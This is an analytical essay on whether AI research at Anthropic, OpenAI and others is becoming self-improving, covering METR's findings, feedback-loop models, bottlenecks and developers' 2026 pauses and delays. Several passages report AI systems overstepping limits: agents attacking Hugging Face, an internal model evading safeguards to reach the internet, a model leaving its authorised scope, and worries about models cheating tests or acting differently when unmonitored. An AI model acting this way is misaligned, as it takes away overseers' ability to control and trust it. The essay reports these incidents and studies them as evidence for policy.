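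Anthropic has not ruled that step out. It told investors that it does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it may change its policy to keep people in control. But according to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus also claims that the company will lose to its competitors if it doesn't fully automate AI development.

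A refusal would also have to cover more than final approval. Suppose that agents propose 500 experiments a week and the staff have time to study 20 of them. If the other 480 go ahead by default, people have examined only 4% of the research, although a person is nominally in charge of all of it. The self-improvement loop could close this way without anyone deciding to close it. To prevent that, a developer would have to limit experiments to the number its staff can understand, and accept that its agents will often be idle.

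## How far has it gone, and could it stall by itself?

Leaving capable agents idle is an expensive precaution, and developers might not need it. In most fields, researchers find the easy ideas first. If AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, self-improvement will slow even if nobody refuses to take part. How likely that is depends on how much AI contributes to the research now, and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or only uses up another easy idea.

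### Code, experiments and judgement

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. In May 2026 the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic, which considers that figure conservative because its system for tracing code to Claude has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. But the share alone doesn't show whether the work has become faster. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, the company may be producing as much code as before, with its staff writing a fifth of it, or five times as much, with its staff writing the same amount as before.

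In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not quality. But METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves.

In a simple model of such an argument, coding accounts for a third of research, meaning that a researcher's output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then doubles output. But if half of the new code is padding, the real increase is only fourfold, and output rises by 59%. Kwa assumes that lines written now are as good and as concise as those written before 2025, and says that others at METR disagree with him.

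Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. But METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes to their projects that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real programming problems.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people in its research teams how much AI helped them. The median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, and there is good reason to think so, because people judge their own speed badly. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI.

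When METR (2026) tested some of the same developers again with later tools, they took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks that AI probably did speed these developers up, and that the trial may have missed the largest gains because some people and tasks stayed out of it. Still, an 18% saving in time makes a person only about 1.2 times as fast, which is far less than four times, although Anthropic's staff were using a newer model.

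Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which makes the models easier to compare. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

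This is strong evidence that the models improved at a particular kind of research work, but Anthropic itself warns against reading the 52 as a real speed-up in training. The factor depends on how much waste the starting program contains. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the programs that train frontier models, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve saved only 1%.

The safety trial in which copies of Claude proposed and ran their own experiments was closer to open-ended research. The copies had to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The copies of Claude reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or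 $22.50 an hour.

The win is less decisive than it looks, because the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Also, agents that can try hundreds of ideas against a fixed score may find one that raises the score more than it helps solve the problem.

Anthropic says that people's remaining advantage is in choosing what to do, so it tried to measure that. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

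The researcher had made a mistake at every one of those moments, so the models faced weak opposition. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This second test is reassuring about the judge, which evidently didn't just prefer whatever a fellow Claude suggested. It also allows a rough estimate of what would happen if the model made every decision. If researchers go wrong at a share q of all such moments, and 20% is about right for Mythos Preview too, the model would choose better at

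0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of them. This is more than half only if q is above 68%. Few researchers are wrong that often. Mythos Preview would probably have been useful as a second opinion, but a laboratory that let it choose every next step would have done worse research.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people still supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so part of the rise could come from more generous ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly nears full automation by the end of that year. The index can't keep growing at the same rate, because it grew at least 26-fold in six months and can't even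 quadruple from 26% without passing 100%. Whether it levels off at 60% or at 99% depends on the remaining tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

A test by researchers outside the companies was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way. These are only two cases, and people who have worked on a question for months may be hard to please. But the results are what one would expect if the models are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing and interpreting them.

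### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Each of these tests covers part of the work, but METR tried to find out whether Anthropic's research as a whole had sped up, and whether AI was the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed researchers and saw data on training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

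METR's figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The figure compares how fast the company's models have gained points since October 2025 with how fast they did before. The models made as much progress in that year as in the two years before it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's overall judgement was more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

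Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

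Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself, since the company might have bought more chips. METR is confident that this is not the explanation, at least for training. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it says this number is very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI has made it roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at METR's low figure of 1.3 and about 2.1 at its high figure of 3.

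METR has less evidence for the 80% than for the 1.9. The company's staff told METR in interviews that AI was speeding up their work dramatically. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that they were up to 12 times as productive with the latest internal model as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

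Anthropic redacted most of the better evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages and turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. According to METR's own summary, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit it together. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

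One such cause may be a change in how developers train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A better training method can speed up progress whether people or AI thought of it.

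METR's figure may also exaggerate the gain on other kinds of tasks, because the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers, which reinforcement learning improves most easily. Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, too. A developer that gained 8 points a year while its competitors gained 14 could speed up by 75% just by matching their pace. METR also gives reasons why its figure could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

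A sceptic may reply that Anthropic was about to sell shares and wanted investors to believe in the loop. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR could lose this access if it fell out with them.

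But the suspicion doesn't fit what METR found. It compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with the private version and other data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company that only wanted to impress investors would have overstated it. Anthropic also had a reason to understate it, since admitting to a doubling would have meant admitting that it had crossed its own warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR could still be wrong, but it is less likely to have talked itself into a finding it didn't expect.

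### When does a loop sustain itself?

Even if METR is right that AI has made research much faster, research won't necessarily keep getting faster. A better microscope speeds up biology without helping anyone build the next microscope. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed in METR's *Notes* a paper that uses economics to model how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

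Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a given set of chips.

1. More research effort brings faster progress, but doubling the effort usually less than doubles the pace. Call the return to effort a, so that the growth rate of A rises with effort to the power a.
2. Ideas get harder to find as software improves. Call the rate at which this happens b, so that for a given effort the growth rate falls with A to the power b.
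3. If AI does the research, better software supplies more research effort. In the simplest case, effort is proportional to A.
4. Putting these together, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^a ÷ A^b, or A^(a − b).

If a is larger than b, each improvement comes faster than the last, even with no extra chips or staff. If a is smaller, improvements keep coming, but each takes longer than the last. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. When b is 0.5, that is about 7% less time if a is 0.6 and about 7% more if a is 0.4. The table shows the effect when b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

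| Return to effort (a) | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 7% longer | 11 months | 7 years |
| 0.1 | 32% longer | 6 years | 23 years |

The first row is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. If a and b never changed, the doublings would speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into seven and a half years. That can't happen, since there must be some limit to how much work a chip can do, and a would fall or b would rise as software approached it. The early stages are surprisingly undramatic. A developer in the first row would need ten doublings before its doubling time halved, and for the first year or two it would be hard to tell apart from a developer in the third row.

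This makes METR's finding hard to interpret. Feedback as weak as in the first row could have doubled the pace of progress within a year only if software had improved a thousandfold in that time. The doubling more probably happened because Anthropic's models went from helping a little with research to helping a lot. The pace could now hold steady at the new level or keep rising. Settling this would require checking whether the pace is still rising a year or two later, because METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to tell now.

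The best-known recent argument that self-improvement could stall by itself comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but argues that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. One reason he gives is that real research is harder than benchmarks, so impressive benchmark numbers, such as the factor of 52 in Anthropic's test, turn into much smaller gains in practice. Another is that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing.

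One way to put Naam's claim into the formula is to set a at a fifth of the value a loop needs to just sustain itself. With b at 0.5, that value is 0.5, so a would be 0.1. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the first doubling takes six months and the tenth takes six years. Progress would at first be fast by the standards of most technologies, but it would not be an explosion.

Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but that claim now looks weaker. He published his essay on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR's report, so he could not have known about the test results of Anthropic's unreleased models. The rest of his case is about whether gains can sustain further gains, which does not depend on whether progress sped up in 2026. He admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

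Noah Smith, the economist who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether the explosion will happen. He doubts that it matters much in practice, since he expects AI to be far beyond people in most things by 2040 either way. But it matters to a developer that fears losing control, because a shrinking doubling time leaves less time to study each model before the next one arrives.

### Chips and other bottlenecks

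The formula accounts only for better software, but a laboratory also needs chips to run experiments, people to check the results, and time to train each new model. Any of these can hold up the rest.

Computer scientists know one version of this problem as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. When AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the total is only about 3.6 times as fast. If it did that 80% instantly, the total would still be no more than 5 times as fast. Anthropic has already met this limit. Once Claude was producing far more code, the people who review code became the bottleneck. The company has also had more ideas for new projects and tools than it can pursue.

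Anthropic replies that the work left for people may be very small. It thinks most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. If people only chose the direction, and this took 5% of the effort, the maximum speedup would be 20 times instead of 5. That is a fair point, but it only counts the time people spend choosing. A badly chosen experiment also wastes time on the chips it runs on, and faster agents can run more bad experiments in the same period.

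Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the same kind of limit means AI must be doing more than it seems, because physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have finished the atomic bomb in half the time. The argument is right, but Linch, who wants governments to intervene, also suggests that a doubling this year may soon become a factor of 4 and then 8.

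The limit counts against that forecast. Cotra estimates that researchers have to become four to nine times as productive to double the pace of progress. If the same ratio holds for each further doubling, they would have to become 16 to 81 times as productive to quadruple the pace, and 64 to 729 times as productive to increase it eightfold. AI may manage this, but the later doublings would be much harder than the first.

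Chips are the most important of these limits, because even the cleverest researcher needs them to run experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and computing power for experiments, so that doubling both doubles the effort and doubling only one raises it by about 41%. If the number of chips stays fixed, better software brings only half the return it did before. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.3 − 0.5), and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The same loop would sustain itself if research needed only AI labour.

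But developers keep buying chips. Let computing power grow at a steady rate g, and let x be the rate at which software improves. Software settles at a steady pace when the growth of effort just makes up for ideas getting harder:

0.5x = 0.3x + 0.3g, so x = 1.5g.

With a fixed human staff and no AI labour, the first term on the right is zero and x is only 0.6g. AI has therefore made software progress two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI labour. But the loop is too weak to sustain itself, so progress would gradually slow if the supply of new chips stopped.

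So METR and Naam could both be largely right. In this model, a loop with a fraction F of the strength it needs to sustain itself multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − F). Naam's estimate, with F between 0.1 and 0.2, would give a long-run gain of 11% to 25%. METR's central figures imply that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which would put F a little under 0.4. That is higher than Naam's estimate but well short of 1, and METR's low figure is consistent with his estimate. The comparison is crude, because it sets one unusual year against a long-run average and because points on a benchmark index are not the same as A. But it does show that a doubled pace alone is not enough to infer an explosion.

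The model also assumes that a and b stay constant, but they may change. If AI became good at choosing research directions, each experiment would teach more and a would rise. Better software could also let researchers learn from experiments that need less computing power, so chips would limit them less. A loop that is too weak in 2026 could therefore become strong enough later, and a loop that is already strong enough could weaken as it nears a limit.

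*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers three things that might slow self-improvement: diminishing returns to new ideas, resource-intensive experiments, and the need to train each new model from scratch. It concludes that none is decisive and that a period of dramatically faster progress remains a real possibility. If training a model takes four months, for example, and each model can help only with the next one, a developer can produce at most three generations a year, however quickly its researchers think. But developers can loosen this limit by overlapping training runs, training an existing model further, or finding ways to train faster. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models within about four months in 2026.

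METR found no sign of a bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic lists ways progress might stall. More data and chips may not give AI the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case AI would need a new basic design. The world may not build chips, power stations and electricity grids fast enough, or some shock may cut off the supply. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, mainly because every ability it can measure is still improving as fast as before. This is reasonable evidence about the next few months but weak evidence about the next few years, because the measurements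 would show little sign of a slowdown until shortly before it began.

A developer relying on a stall for safety would need it to come early enough. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the world's most important software. If progress stopped tomorrow, models would still have those abilities and would still sometimes fail to do what their makers want.

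## What happens when one developer holds back?

If self-improvement doesn't stall by itself, a developer that fears it can still slow down without waiting for others. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so more than once in 2026. Their conduct that year is some of the best evidence on whether reluctance changes what a company does or only what its executives say. Both had promised years earlier to hold back if the technology became dangerous enough.

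### Two early promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious and "value-aligned" and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

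A company that kept this promise would end a race just when the pressure to cut corners was greatest. But OpenAI did not step aside for any other project in 2026, and it decides for itself whether another project shares its values and how likely that project is to succeed. The clause also doesn't apply while OpenAI believes it is level or ahead, which is easy to believe in a close race.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to train no new model until it could be sure that its precautions were good enough, whatever its competitors were doing. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The new policy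 promises openness and safety efforts that match those of competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

Kaplan may be right about the effects of stopping. If a less careful company would take Anthropic's place within weeks, Anthropic could lose its position by stopping and make nobody safer. But competitors were pressing ahead in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. If the promise lapses whenever a competitor carries on, the public can't rely on it, because one nearly always will. The new policy is at least a more accurate guide to what the company would do.

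Anthropic had already tried holding back alone. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the chatbot boom began before Claude was on the market. The delay gave Anthropic time to study its own model without giving the rest of the world any more time to prepare.

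### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It announced on 18 August that this pause had lasted two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's post *Path to Astra*. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, to selected customers. The pause probably delayed that model by weeks at most.

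Anthropic also stopped some work that August after security incidents of its own. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Neither company stopped all training.

OpenAI's second pause was much broader. Business Standard reports that in September an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run involved. According to the Press Trust of India, it then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Work on weaker models could continue.

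This pause is the closest any large developer came in 2026 to what the argument from reluctance predicts. A model that can't use tools can't run experiments or change code, so during the pause OpenAI's best models could do little to help build their successors. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that further safeguards were in place. Tying the length of the pause to safety makes more sense than choosing a date in advance, but OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough.

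OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage. This is plausible, because Google and Anthropic released new models in the weeks that followed. It is harder to know how much of that disadvantage OpenAI would have faced anyway. A company whose models keep escaping has to repair its security at some point, and an escape that harmed customers could set it back far more than losing a few weeks of training.

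The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that pauses training loses time, but one that shelves a finished model also loses the income from work it has already paid for. Still, OpenAI had selfish reasons for caution, since customers would soon have complained about an agent that did things they hadn't authorised. The decision shows that a developer will hold back a model it can't control well enough to sell. It is weaker evidence that a developer would hold back a model that behaves well for customers and is dangerous mainly because of what it might build next.

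### Anthropic's six weeks

In the autumn, Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's essay, and outlined a law to slow all frontier developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

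The delay was meant to protect the new model's weights, the numerical values that make up a model, and to improve its alignment. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and UA.News reports that more than 100 others were following. These included some leaders of the capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

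*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training or will see the day it starts. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which told investors that it had recently put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The post accepts that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus date also means that Anthropic chose the delay before it announced, on 10 November, that it had met its own threshold for automated research, so the delay wasn't an automatic consequence of meeting that threshold.

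The delay also didn't stop Anthropic from selling new models. Tech Trenches notes that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's essay. This rise doesn't show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing, because they had known about it for a month. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as the blogger admits.

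Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long a six-week delay to one pre-training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median result was only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Staff can use the six weeks to find better training methods, so the run that starts in January may produce a better model than a November run would have.

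Even so, the delay could be worth more than three days. Anthropic needs to have security in place before the weights exist, because a thief who copies them can keep the model for good. If a less careful developer stole them, it could skip months of work. Six extra weeks of security work could prevent this, even if Anthropic then trains a model just as capable as the one it had planned. But Anthropic could have moved the same engineers to security years earlier without delaying anything.

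### The 14-day wait

Amodei's other measure attracted less attention but concerns self-improvement more directly. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, safety and security work is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

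The comparison is a good one because a fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. During a 14-day wait, staff have to keep using the older model, so they do only as much research as they could have done in 9.3 days with the new one, and lose 4.7 days. That adds about 4% to the research time for the next model if the work takes 120 days, or about 16% if AI has cut it to 30. If each new model were so good that its predecessor was almost useless by comparison, Anthropic would lose nearly the full 14 days every time.

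Lifland expects the wait to matter more than the pre-training delay. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over research, his model predicts that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. He also values the practice a company would get in slowing down in this way.

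But Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and the second can be hard to judge. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. A team that wanted to use the new model on the first day could often find a safety reason to do so.

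Fourteen days is also a short time to study a model, and the wait is useful only if people do study it and can act on what they find. Two weeks might be enough to notice that a model cheats on tests, but a fault that appears once in a million tasks, or only when nothing indicates that the model is being monitored, could easily take longer to find.

### Holding back the product or the research

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had accepted a delay nearly three times as long as the autumn one. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Claude Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. The delay probably also cost Anthropic a good deal of revenue.

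Delaying the release did much less to slow self-improvement. In March, before the public had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers were already using it in their own work. A developer that delays a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but can still use it to build the next one. The delay may also increase the developer's advantage over competitors who have only the older public models. For someone who fears a rival AI, the date a developer starts using a model in its own research therefore matters more than the date the model goes on sale. Of Anthropic's measures in 2026, the 14-day wait came closest to limiting this internal use.

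### The case for and against pausing alone

Anthropic had argued in June that one developer could pause immediately but would achieve much less than several pausing together. A lone pause "would change who the front-runner is", but it would not start the wider discussion the company thought was missing. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if each could verify that the others had stopped.

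Tech Trenches had described this offer at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor will always carry on. That is a little harsh, since if every developer makes the same offer, they learn that they all want to slow down and lack only a way to check. Anthropic also said it would help to develop one. But it stated an expectation rather than a promise, and the offer commits it to nothing until somebody builds a way to check.

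It also seems to conflict with what Amodei wrote in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these. Perhaps he was writing about a long halt and the June essay was about a short, coordinated one; if not, the company has offered to do something its chief executive doesn't want.

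Anthropic's claim about the front-runner is strongest for a long pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which mocks the plan, quotes Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead could pause for six weeks and keep half its lead. If it paused for six months, it would probably fall behind. But a developer in second place can hold back without changing who leads. Holding back might even make the leader more careful, since in the model by Armstrong and colleagues the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

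Critics of the companies think the problem is simpler. ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser told AI companies they are free to stop if they believe their products are dangerous. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) jokingly makes a similar point, that Altman is in a position to do something about his own concern.

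The adviser is right that the companies can stop. The delays of 2026 prove it, and they count against any executive who claims to have no choice. But his reply works best for a danger that comes only from a company's own product. A car maker that finds a fault in its brakes can make the roads safer by stopping sales, even if no other car maker does. If Anthropic stopped, the world would still face whatever OpenAI and Google built. The government also isn't neutral, since the companies have been competing with the approval of a White House that doesn't want to lose America's edge over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

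A better argument for acting alone is that other companies may copy what one company does. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top." When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

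This probably does happen, because good researchers are scarce and many of them worry about safety. But Amodei admits that the method works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has to keep making better models to have more influence over how others make theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without that assumption, it is hard to know whether the practices that spread justify speeding up the field.

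Lifland, unlike Amodei, wants a full pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious about slowing down. Competitors learn little from a pause that requires no sacrifice, so the signal would be more convincing if the developer gave up a lot. By that measure, OpenAI's September pause was a stronger signal than Anthropic's 14-day wait. But a pause that requires a large sacrifice is also harder to keep up, and if a developer abandoned it after a month because nobody had followed, others might conclude that restraint doesn't work.

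### Did anyone else slow down?

OpenAI's September pause had been public for about two months by the end of November, long enough for competitors to respond. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases don't suggest that Google was slowing down, but they are a poor measure of restraint, because a company that cut back its training in October could still have finished models to sell in November.

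The evidence on Anthropic is more direct, because METR's staff were at the company until 29 October and found its models improving about twice as fast as before. By 26 October, Anthropic had decided to delay its next pre-training run. This was a month after OpenAI's pause and about six weeks after Amodei called for slower progress in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The timing is consistent with a response to OpenAI, but Anthropic told investors it was delaying the run to protect against theft, and it would probably have needed that protection whatever OpenAI did.

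Meta is an unclear case. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported, but he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

In the first days of December, it was too early to tell whether anyone would follow Anthropic's delay. OpenAI responded to Anthropic the same day with an essay proposing limits on how far superintelligent systems may surpass people. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also called for common standards, so that companies taking longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI did not announce a six-week delay or a 14-day wait of its own in the essay.

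Competitors did copy one of Anthropic's unilateral steps. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reports. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month recommended similar steps. This supports Amodei's view that a good example can spread quickly. But a company that delays loses more ground when its competitors don't, whereas the burden of hosting evaluators is about the same whatever competitors do.

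Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had said much the same in June. By December each company had tried slowing down on its own, but they had not yet agreed to do it at the same time.

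## Could law or international agreement prevent it?

A law could make every developer in a country slow down at once, and a treaty could do the same across several countries. That would remove much of the disadvantage that OpenAI and Anthropic faced when they slowed down alone, because a developer loses fewer customers when its competitors have to wait too. Some past attempts by scientists and governments to restrain dangerous technologies have worked.

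### Four earlier attempts

In July 1974 eleven biologists in the United States, led by Paul Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The moratorium had lasted only seven months and required little sacrifice. Most of the researchers worked at universities, so they lost time but no sales, and anyone who cheated would have had to publish the results to get credit for them. Company scientists already dominate AI, and Berg warned in *Nature* in 2008 that this approach would come too late once they dominated a field.

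Human cloning looked possible after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Many countries banned the cloning of people, but the United Nations agreed only on a non-binding declaration, in 2005. Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The bans may not be the main reason, because Dolly was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few people want a clone enough to accept such odds. Norms can do little to stop one determined person, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed in 2018 when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited.

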